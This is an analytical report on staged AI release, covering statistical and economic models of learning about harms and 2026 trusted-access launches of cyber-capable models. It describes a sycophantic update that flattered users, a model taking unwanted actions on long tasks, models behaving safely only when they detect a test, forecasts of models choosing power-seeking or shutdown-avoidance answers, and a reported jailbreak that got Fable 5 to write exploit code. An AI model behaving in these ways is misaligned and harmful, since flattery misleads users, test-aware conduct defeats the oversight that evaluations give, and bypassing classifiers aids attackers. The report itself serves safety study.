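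The rollback worked fairly well because OpenAI had kept the earlier version, though it came too late for anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence consisted of testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Under this policy, OpenAI needs less evidence to justify a delay. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, and to announce even minor updates along with their known limitations.

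The case also shows a gap in guidance that calls for new reviews only after major updates. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, recommends reviewing a model again if an update greatly expands its abilities or poses new risks. OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle, and afterward concluded that no launch is small. A company following PAI's advice might not have started another review for such an update.

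### Is staging needed if other precautions are good?

Some people who follow AI companies' safety practices doubt that staged release adds much to other precautions against misuse. They argue that most new models are only slightly more capable than those already available, so there is little need to smooth the transition. If a developer also tests well enough to find any dangerous ability, leaves a safety margin, makes the model resist jailbreaks and monitors how people use and fine-tune it, staging the release might delay its benefits without preventing much harm. They accept that no company yet does all of this very well, and that staging will matter more once small improvements could enable a catastrophe.

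The earlier numerical example of a two-period release supports part of this argument. If better testing before release lowered the probability of harm from 15% to 5%, staging would give up 8.55 in expected benefits and avoid at most 3.8 in expected losses, so full release would be better even if the first stage detected every harm. But if the harm caused a loss of 100 per period instead of 40, staging would be better again, provided the first stage detected the harm more than about 81% of the time.

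These figures are based on the assumption that the developer cannot take back a full release. The sceptics' case is stronger when a model is available only through an API, unless a user gets dangerous instructions before the developer closes their account.

A developer also has to know that its precautions work, and it may not find out until people use the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some of the company's staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions before restoring limited access. The company considered this further support for iterative deployment, but the evidence favours a small first stage more than a wide release, since the failures appeared while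 few people had access. The sceptics' argument about misuse does not cover these failures, which were unwanted actions by the model.

With GPT-4o, by contrast, the small trial missed the same problem as the tests, so it added little protection. Even the sceptics would keep some staging for a model that could make misuse noticeably easier. They would have the developer withhold fine-tuning and the software that lets the model work as an agent at first, or limit unvetted users to a number it can monitor closely.

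## What a limited release can show: statistical and economic models

When a first stage passes without a harmful event, the developer still has to decide how large the next stage may be. The system may be safe, or the harm may be too rare to have appeared yet. Statisticians can calculate how common a harm could be even though none has been observed. Economists have asked how quickly people should adopt a technology while they are still learning about its dangers.

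### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system has the same probability *p* of causing a certain harm, and one use does not affect another. The probability of *n* uses without harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

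This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who may mistake a complication rate of zero for proof of safety. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the death rate is no higher than about 3%.

In a hypothetical example, a company records a million uses of its chatbot without a harmful event. The upper bound on the rate of harm is three events per million uses. If the public then uses the chatbot a billion times a day, the trial result still allows for up to 3,000 harmful events a day. To lower the bound to one event a day, the company would need three billion uses without a harmful event, which is three days of public use at that volume.

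The figure of 3,000 is an upper bound, not a forecast, and the true number may be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the overstatement of risk grows when a developer treats such bounds as estimates and combines them. If the company looked for ten kinds of harm in a million uses and saw none, adding the ten separate bounds would give 30 events per million uses. But the bound for the total is still three per million, because none of the ten harms occurred in those uses.

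The rule also assumes that the company notices every harmful event. If the company notices only one in ten, the bound rises to 30 per million uses, or 30,000 a day. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update was an extreme case, because it measured users' approval, and those users liked the fault.

A trial long enough to detect rare and serious harms may be impractical. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its maker would need about 275 million miles without a death.

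### Building confidence while exposure grows

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how much longer a self-driving car can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, a period they call the confidence horizon. This is a more modest goal than proving that the car is safe for its whole life. If the car reaches the horizon without a mishap, the additional experience justifies a longer one.

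Their method requires some confidence before operation starts. Let *P* be the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all, judging by how its makers built and checked it. If it does have a fault, let *s* be the chance that it would still get through the first stage without a mishap. A second stage *k* times as large then passes without a mishap with probability

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*s*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*s*].

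Nobody knows *s*, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that gives the worst result. For example, if *P* is 82% and the second stage is as large as the first, the worst value of *s* is about 48%. A fault that caused mishaps more often would probably have appeared already, and one that caused them less often would probably stay hidden in the second stage too. After a clean first stage, the probability of a fault falls from 18% to about 9%. A faulty system has a 52% chance of a mishap in the second stage, so the overall risk is about 5%.

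The table shows the prior confidence *P* that a developer needs for different sizes of the next stage.

| Size of next stage relative to all past operation | *P* needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A clean record helps a lot when the next stage is small, but it adds almost nothing when the release expands by a factor of 100. In that case, the developer has to rely on its initial beliefs.

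The horizon is an amount of use, so it runs out faster when use grows. Bishop and colleagues give the example of five vehicles that operate on a controlled site, such as a mine, for 24 months without a mishap, or 120 vehicle-months. With a *P* of 92%, the operator can be 95% confident of no mishap in five times as much further operation, or 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use this up, but if the maker starts adding ten vehicles a month, it would last only about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the time remaining above 15 months.

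The same reasoning applies to software, whose use can grow much faster than a fleet of vehicles. If use of a chatbot doubles every month, a fivefold allowance lasts about 2.6 months, however long the chatbot has operated safely. With the same allowance, the company in the earlier example could be confident about the next five million uses after its million clean ones. At a billion uses a day, those five million would take just over seven minutes.

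The value of *P* is the hardest part to justify. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both had been expensive to develop and check. Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, gives a calculation that applies to any safety case. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of a mishap at one in ten million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is really one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

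Bishop and colleagues think it plausible that a simple safety device in a controlled site has no dangerous fault, but they do not claim this for a car on public roads. For cars, they suggest using confidence that the failure rate is extremely low, which works only for a short initial period. If people already jailbreak a general-purpose chatbot, its developer cannot assign a high probability to the chatbot having no faults. The developer might apply the method to a narrower and more severe event if it has independent reasons to think the event impossible.

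The calculation also requires that the system and the way people use it stay the same. AI developers often update their models, and each update makes past experience less relevant. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have extended these methods so that evidence from before a change can support claims about the changed system, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. The GPT-4o update shows why developers cannot simply assume this.

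A single mishap removes all the confidence the method has built. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in an early stage, when even one serious accident would be alarming. But this sensitivity makes the method unsuitable for a large fleet, which will eventually have accidents even if each car is acceptably safe.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A developer can learn more from a small trial by measuring how close the system came to failing. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times out of 1,000 will usually look harmless if a tester tries it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt produces a harmful behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability.

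An outcome that is very unlikely on any one prompt can become likely over many prompts, just as a leak becomes likely when many people hold a copy of a model's weights.

Most of the danger often comes from a few unusually effective prompts, and a larger release will include more effective ones than the trial did. To forecast how effective, Jones and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in a small test set.
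2. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the number of prompts one would expect to try before finding one that dangerous. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that these points should lie roughly on a straight line.
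4. They extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release and convert the score there back into a probability.

For the main experiments, the researchers had a version of Claude write requests for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Across all their experiments, they extrapolated by a factor of up to 1,000.

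Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler statistical method. If the 72% and the average describe the same forecasts, the rest missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large were small in absolute terms.

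Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate may lead a developer to proceed when it should not.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but the set had only 10,000 requests. They also forecast how often a model would choose, in multiple-choice questions, options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were fairly accurate, but a model may act differently when carrying out a task.

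Jones and colleagues expect their forecasting method to work for releases with billions of requests, but their largest simulated release had 500,000. The straight line used for the forecast could bend at a scale that nobody has tested. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by updating the forecast during each stage of a release. Jones and colleagues also suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability seen so far, which could warn the developer before the first actual failure. A release condition could set a limit on that probability.

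### When a quiet stage misleads

The forecasts apply only if the prompts in the trial resemble those after release, and the rule of three makes the same assumption about uses. When this is doubtful, it helps to ask how likely the first stage would have been to reveal the harm. Let *μ* be the probability beforehand that the system is harmful, and *d* the chance that the stage would reveal this. After a quiet stage, the probability of harm is

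*μ*(1 − *d*) / [*μ*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *μ*].

If *μ* is 15%, a quiet stage lowers the probability to under 2% when *d* is 90% and to about 8% when *d* is 50%. When *d* is zero, the probability stays at 15%, no matter how many times the system is used.

Unrepresentative early users lower *d*. Bishop and colleagues warn against predicting a car's safety in winter from tests in summer, and note that a single test vehicle cannot cover all the regions where a fleet will operate. Suppose teenagers account for 1,000 of the million uses in the invented chatbot trial, but 50 million of the billion daily uses after release. The upper bound for teenagers is three in 1,000, so up to 150,000 harmful events a day could occur among teenagers alone. Setting a separate limit for each group, as in the earlier hospital example, guards against this.

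Repeated uses may also be too similar to count as separate evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. More failure-free tests can eventually reduce such an assessor's confidence that the failure rate is low, because a very long run without failures may suggest that the tests resemble one another. Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor allows for the possibility that the software has no faults, but it still levels off short of certainty.

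An attacker who has found a reliable jailbreak may save it until the model gains a useful function or more valuable targets depend on it, since using the jailbreak early would let the developer fix the weakness. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. A developer can learn more about such attackers by paying skilled testers to attack the model than by counting days without an attack.

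Other harms, like the liver damage from fialuridine, take time to develop. Observing a million people who use a chatbot for one day reveals little about the effects of relying on it for a year. Adding users can't substitute for longer observation, so the developer has to follow some of the early users for longer before expanding.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it has learned to act safely under observation, a clean test record is mainly evidence of how it behaves when observed. Requests from real users in a limited release are harder to distinguish from normal use, but this advantage disappears if early access includes obvious signs of a trial, such as instructions that mention an evaluation. The developer then has to remove those signs and check whether the behaviour changes, because collecting more results under the same conditions does not solve the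 problem.

### Two models of adoption

Economists have used the same formula for updating beliefs to study how fast a whole society should adopt AI. They compare the choices of private companies with those of a hypothetical planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, such as education and transport. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage in those sectors grows with the technology's capabilities.

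As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more optimistic. In a numerical example, the initial probability that there will ever be a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The planner therefore lets the least dangerous sectors switch first and the others later. Adoption starts slowly and typically speeds up once a disaster seems unlikely.

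A faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption. In the example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and the planner discounts future output at 4%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

This happens partly because faster growth makes the technology more damaging if it goes wrong. Suppose a sector suffers permanent damage that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology. Its present value is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, at the lower growth rate, and 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or 500, at the higher one. Delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

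The result depends on the damage exceeding what the technology produces in a sector. If the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption. The difference between 71 and 500 years is so large partly because 3.8% is very close to the discount rate, so the exact number of years deserves little weight. Acemoglu and Lensman say their conclusions depend on their assumptions and call for caution.

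Acemoglu and Lensman find that private companies adopt a new technology too early if they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax equal to the damage that companies don't bear in each sector would correct this, but governments may not know enough to set it. They suggest a simpler rule, under which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely and high-risk sectors must wait until a set date.

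In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence about a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning", because it is as if researchers could assess the harm without releasing anything. He questions this assumption and instead assumes that society learns about harms by using AI. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives his examples of harms that are hard to assess in any other way, including misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers.

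Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals that period's adoption as a share of full adoption. A release at one-tenth of full scale therefore has a 10% chance of revealing the harm, while a full release is certain to reveal it. If society can reverse adoption, a full release at the start may be best even when the technology will probably cause a loss in the first period, because the planner learns whether to continue.

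The table shows how the assumption about learning affects the planner's best choice for the first period. It uses the payoffs from the earlier two-period example (a gain of 10 per period if the system is safe, a loss of 40 if it is harmful), with no discounting.

| How the planner learns | 15% chance of harm, reversible | 15%, irreversible | 25%, reversible | 25%, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
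| Only from use | Full release | Release at about 71% of full scale | Full release | No release |
| From tests that find half of all harmful systems without any use | Full release | Wait for the tests | Wait for the tests | Wait for the tests |

When the chance of harm is 15% and a release can't be undone, the best choice depends on how the planner can learn about the harm. If only use can reveal it, waiting produces no information, and a fairly large release is best. If tests can find it, the best choice is not to release the system during testing, because the planner may come to regret the commitment.

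Reversibility favours adoption under both assumptions, since the planner can undo a mistake. But a planner who learns only from use and cannot reverse the release may have to give up the technology if the initial risk is high enough. At an initial risk of 25%, the information gained from use is not worth the expected harm.

Neither assumption fits every harm. A company can test in a laboratory whether a model gives instructions for making a poison, but it cannot test how millions of students will learn after years of using the model. Gans's assumption that detection grows in proportion to scale understates how well small trials can reveal common harms. If one use in 1,000 causes visible damage, a trial of 10,000 uses will almost certainly reveal it, and a larger release would add risk without adding much information. If only one use in a billion causes visible damage, a trial of a million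 uses has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, and doubling the number of uses roughly doubles that chance. Staged release is therefore most useful for harms that testers cannot find in advance but that occur often enough to appear in a small group of users.

Gans's practical advice is closer to staged release than his model might suggest. His Project Syndicate article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommended running more small-scale experiments instead of pausing, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

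*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for regulators. The regulator first decides whether a company may release an algorithm immediately or must try it in a restricted setting. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve a public release or require withdrawal. In the model, this procedure achieves the best outcome for society. A tax on expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their expectations. The procedure still needs a trial that can reveal the harm, so it does not settle the disagreement about how society learns.

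### Pausing late

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers a harm that would end all further learning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had helped draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, here compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. The condition is ordinary disease and ageing, which he thinks superintelligence might cure. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Bostrom replies that one could equally claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

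Bostrom counts only effects on people alive today. Suppose the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone at once. If the probability of that catastrophe is *c*, developing superintelligence increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *c*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *c* below about 97%.

Such a calculation can justify launching a very dangerous system, but not necessarily immediately, because a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by enough. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so on the simplest version of this view, a year's pause must lower the probability of catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points to outweigh the deaths during that year.

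For many of the settings he tries, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until developers have the capability, then pausing briefly before full deployment. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his phrase for this, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". About the same number of lives are lost in a month of delay whether it comes early or late, but safety researchers may learn more in that month if they can study the actual system. If progress then slows, the benefit of another month eventually no longer outweighs the lives lost, and the pause should end.

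Bostrom's late pause differs from the one proposed in the 2023 pause letter, which asked companies to stop before training anything stronger than GPT-4. It resembles the last step of a staged release, when the system is already built but few people can use it. It depends on the developer being able to contain the system during the pause. If the system could escape or be stolen, building it would already have created much of the danger. The developer must also be willing to stop when it is closest to an enormous reward and competitors may be close behind.

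The conclusion depends heavily on whose lives count. By the same arithmetic, a plan certain to kill 97.1% of people would be worthwhile if the survivors could live for 1,400 years, but hardly anyone would accept such a plan. In his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out the perspective of minimising the risk of human extinction, and that other important factors would also affect which timing is best overall. Someone who counts future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk, because extinction would also prevent all those future lives.

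## April to October 2026: powerful models go first to selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest model to only about 50 organisations. OpenAI and Google later began releases in a similar way. In this practice, called trusted access, a developer gives a model, or its riskier functions, only to vetted users. Developers adopted it mainly because their models had become very good at finding flaws in software.

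### Why defenders need the model first

A model that finds a flaw in a web browser is useful both to the company that makes the browser and to a thief. The thief can attack as soon as he knows about the flaw, but the company has to write a fix, test it and persuade millions of people to install it.

Suppose the model finds the flaw in a day, the repair takes two weeks, and most users install it within another month. If everyone gets the model on the same day, thieves can attack most machines for about six weeks. If the company gets the model two months earlier, most machines have the repair before thieves get the model.

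The first stage of such a release therefore lets early users repair the software that a cyber-capable model could attack. It also helps the developer learn about the model, which was why OpenAI published the small versions of GPT-2. The safety of the next stage depends partly on how much software the early users repair. They can start during the part of the adaptation buffer when only the developer would otherwise have the model.

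### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April as a general-purpose model that surpassed "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. It did not plan to make the model generally available, but selected organisations would use it to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software.

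The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

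Some of the flaws were decades old. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

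A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists results from outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. With the model's help, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The outside results count against that denial, but Anthropic chose which ones to list. The Firefox comparison also used two different versions of the browser, so the difference in results may not be due entirely to the model.

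### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, most of them at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 91% as real flaws but only 62% as high or critical, so the model often overrated the severity of real flaws.

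Open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Schneier complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic had already explained in its update that publishing details before a fix would help attackers. It has also published a cryptographic hash of each report, a short code that will let outsiders check later that nobody has altered the text. It attributed the small number of patches partly to timing, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

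That explanation no longer holds. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a copy of the public figures posted to a security mailing list, shows that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. The 90 days for those flaws ended in August. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) put the totals at 5,087 flaws and 629 patches. Even if all 629 patches repaired flaws from the May group, about 60% of that group would still be unpatched.

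Between the two dates, Anthropic disclosed six or seven new flaws for each additional patch it knew of. The true repair rate may be somewhat better, because maintainers do not always announce repairs, and some of the flaws may not be real, since Anthropic sent many of the reports without an independent check. The security company VulnCheck calculated after five months that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the project's findings. This rate is lower because it counts everything the models flagged, most of which had never reached a maintainer.

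Companies that own their code have done better. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker, publicly available model. Early access to a model therefore helps most when recipients have the authority and staff to make repairs. Anthropic originally budgeted far more for use of the model than for open-source groups, a split that did not reflect how scarce such recipients would be. In June the company said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

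### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's administration had so far opposed new rules for AI. On 2 June he signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities.

The process would work as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold, using classified tests, and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
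2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the partners who will get early access.

The 30 days for review come before the limited release, so a developer could spend a month on the review and then several more weeks on a trial with partners before the public release. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

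The order also directed officials to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches. The clearinghouse is a more direct response than the review to the bottleneck that Glasswing had exposed.

The section on the review does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models. This is weak precaution, since the government can look for dangers but the developer may proceed without its consent. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless thought the voluntary framework had mandatory implications. A company that wants government contracts, or fears other kinds of regulation, may find it hard to decline a review.

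### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

The difference lies largely in classifiers that stop Fable 5 from doing cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. For example, a programmer who asks the model to find weaknesses in a login page may only be protecting their own website, but an attacker could ask the same thing. Blocking doubtful requests also leaves a margin for error, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only harmless functions.

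With this division, Anthropic could offer the model's other abilities widely without waiting for people to fix the world's software. The safety of the general release depends on the classifiers, because anyone who defeated them completely would have something close to Mythos 5.

Only a week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had said that all developers, including Anthropic, had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for such a release. The company says it doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, and that testers from the US and British governments, private organisations and its own teams attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks. That is substantial evidence, but Anthropic had not specified in its May and early June announcements how strong the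 safeguards needed to be, so outsiders had no release condition to check the decision against.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models remained available.

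Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic later learned that officials had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

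Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit could produce the same code. By the standard of marginal risk, the bypass therefore added almost nothing to what people could already do. Anthropic did this testing itself, but Alex Stamos, an outside expert who examined an analysis of Amazon's research, reached a similar conclusion.

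The company then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

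The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. Most of these promises have little to do with the technique Amazon found, so the negotiations covered much more than the danger that had apparently prompted the order.

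### Was the order proportionate and fair?

The European Commission's tests for precautionary measures do not bind the United States, but proportionality and non-discrimination are useful standards for judging the order.

Officials had some reason to act quickly. Fable 5 was already available to hundreds of millions of people, and it shared its underlying model with a product that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. Officials may not have known on the first day how much further the bypass could go. A suspension of a few days while experts investigated would have been easy to defend.

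On the evidence now public, the order was disproportionate. The concern was about cyberattacks, but the order cut off people who used Fable 5 for translation or accounting. Yet an American criminal could have kept his access under its terms. Officials could instead have required Anthropic to tighten its classifiers or disable cybersecurity tasks while it worked on a repair. The suspension lasted 19 days, even though Anthropic had pointed out on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws.

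The order is also hard to reconcile with non-discrimination, because the government left other models with the same demonstrated ability on the market. The government could argue that the models were not comparable, because a more complete bypass of Fable 5 would have exposed abilities the others lacked. That is a good reason to examine Fable 5 more closely, but the reported bypass exposed no such ability.

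The distinction by nationality is harder to defend. The order treated an engineer protecting a hospital in Japan the same as a spy working for a hostile state. One possible explanation is that export law commonly distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the order as an escalation that obliges AI companies to consider how they would check who their users are.

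The government may have had evidence it did not publish. But a company that does not know the reason for a restriction cannot easily show that the reason no longer applies.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes users beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily people could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two criteria. A government that adopted such a scale could state in advance which scores would justify a warning, a repair or a suspension.

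### GPT-5.6 starts with about 20 customers

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 in three sizes, the strongest being Sol. On 26 June it gave all three to a small group of partners. The government had asked for this limited start, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

OpenAI judged Sol to be below its Critical threshold. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack without help. OpenAI still chose a phased release, partly because it thought its tests could not cover every use.

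The preview also showed that competitors were catching up quickly. On one test of exploit-writing, OpenAI found Sol competitive with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 80 days earlier, while producing about a third as much text. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months. OpenAI's result suggests that defenders should not count on having that long, although one company's result on one test does not refute the forecast.

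OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. A trial with selected partners is much better suited to the second question. If a classifier blocks one ordinary request in 100, even 20 customers will notice within days. Those customers are unlikely to attempt serious crimes, however, so a lack of misuse among them is weak evidence of how the public will behave. To test whether the safeguards stopped misuse, OpenAI had to rely mainly on red-teaming, including automated attacks that used over 700,000 GPU hours.

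The public release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). The limited stage had lasted 13 days.

### Astra, Argon and the terms today

By September, OpenAI was withholding some functions as well as delaying general access. GPT-6 Astra was the first model it classed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

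Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but at first gave it mainly to selected cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind Program. The program is meant for defenders including governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets each organisation and restricts access to approved teams, which may not resell or share it. Two weeks after the announcement, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that vetted defenders get a version without the cyber guardrails and that Google planned to admit hundreds more partners.

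Anthropic has kept its two products, and by November 2026 the newest versions were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, because the model's knowledge of biology could also help people make weapons.

The table gives the latest terms announced for each model or its successor.

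| Model | Who got it first | Who can use it now | What remains restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | About 50 organisations, from April | Vetted organisations | The whole product |
| Claude Fable | The general public, from 9 June | The general public | Dangerous cyber and biology tasks |
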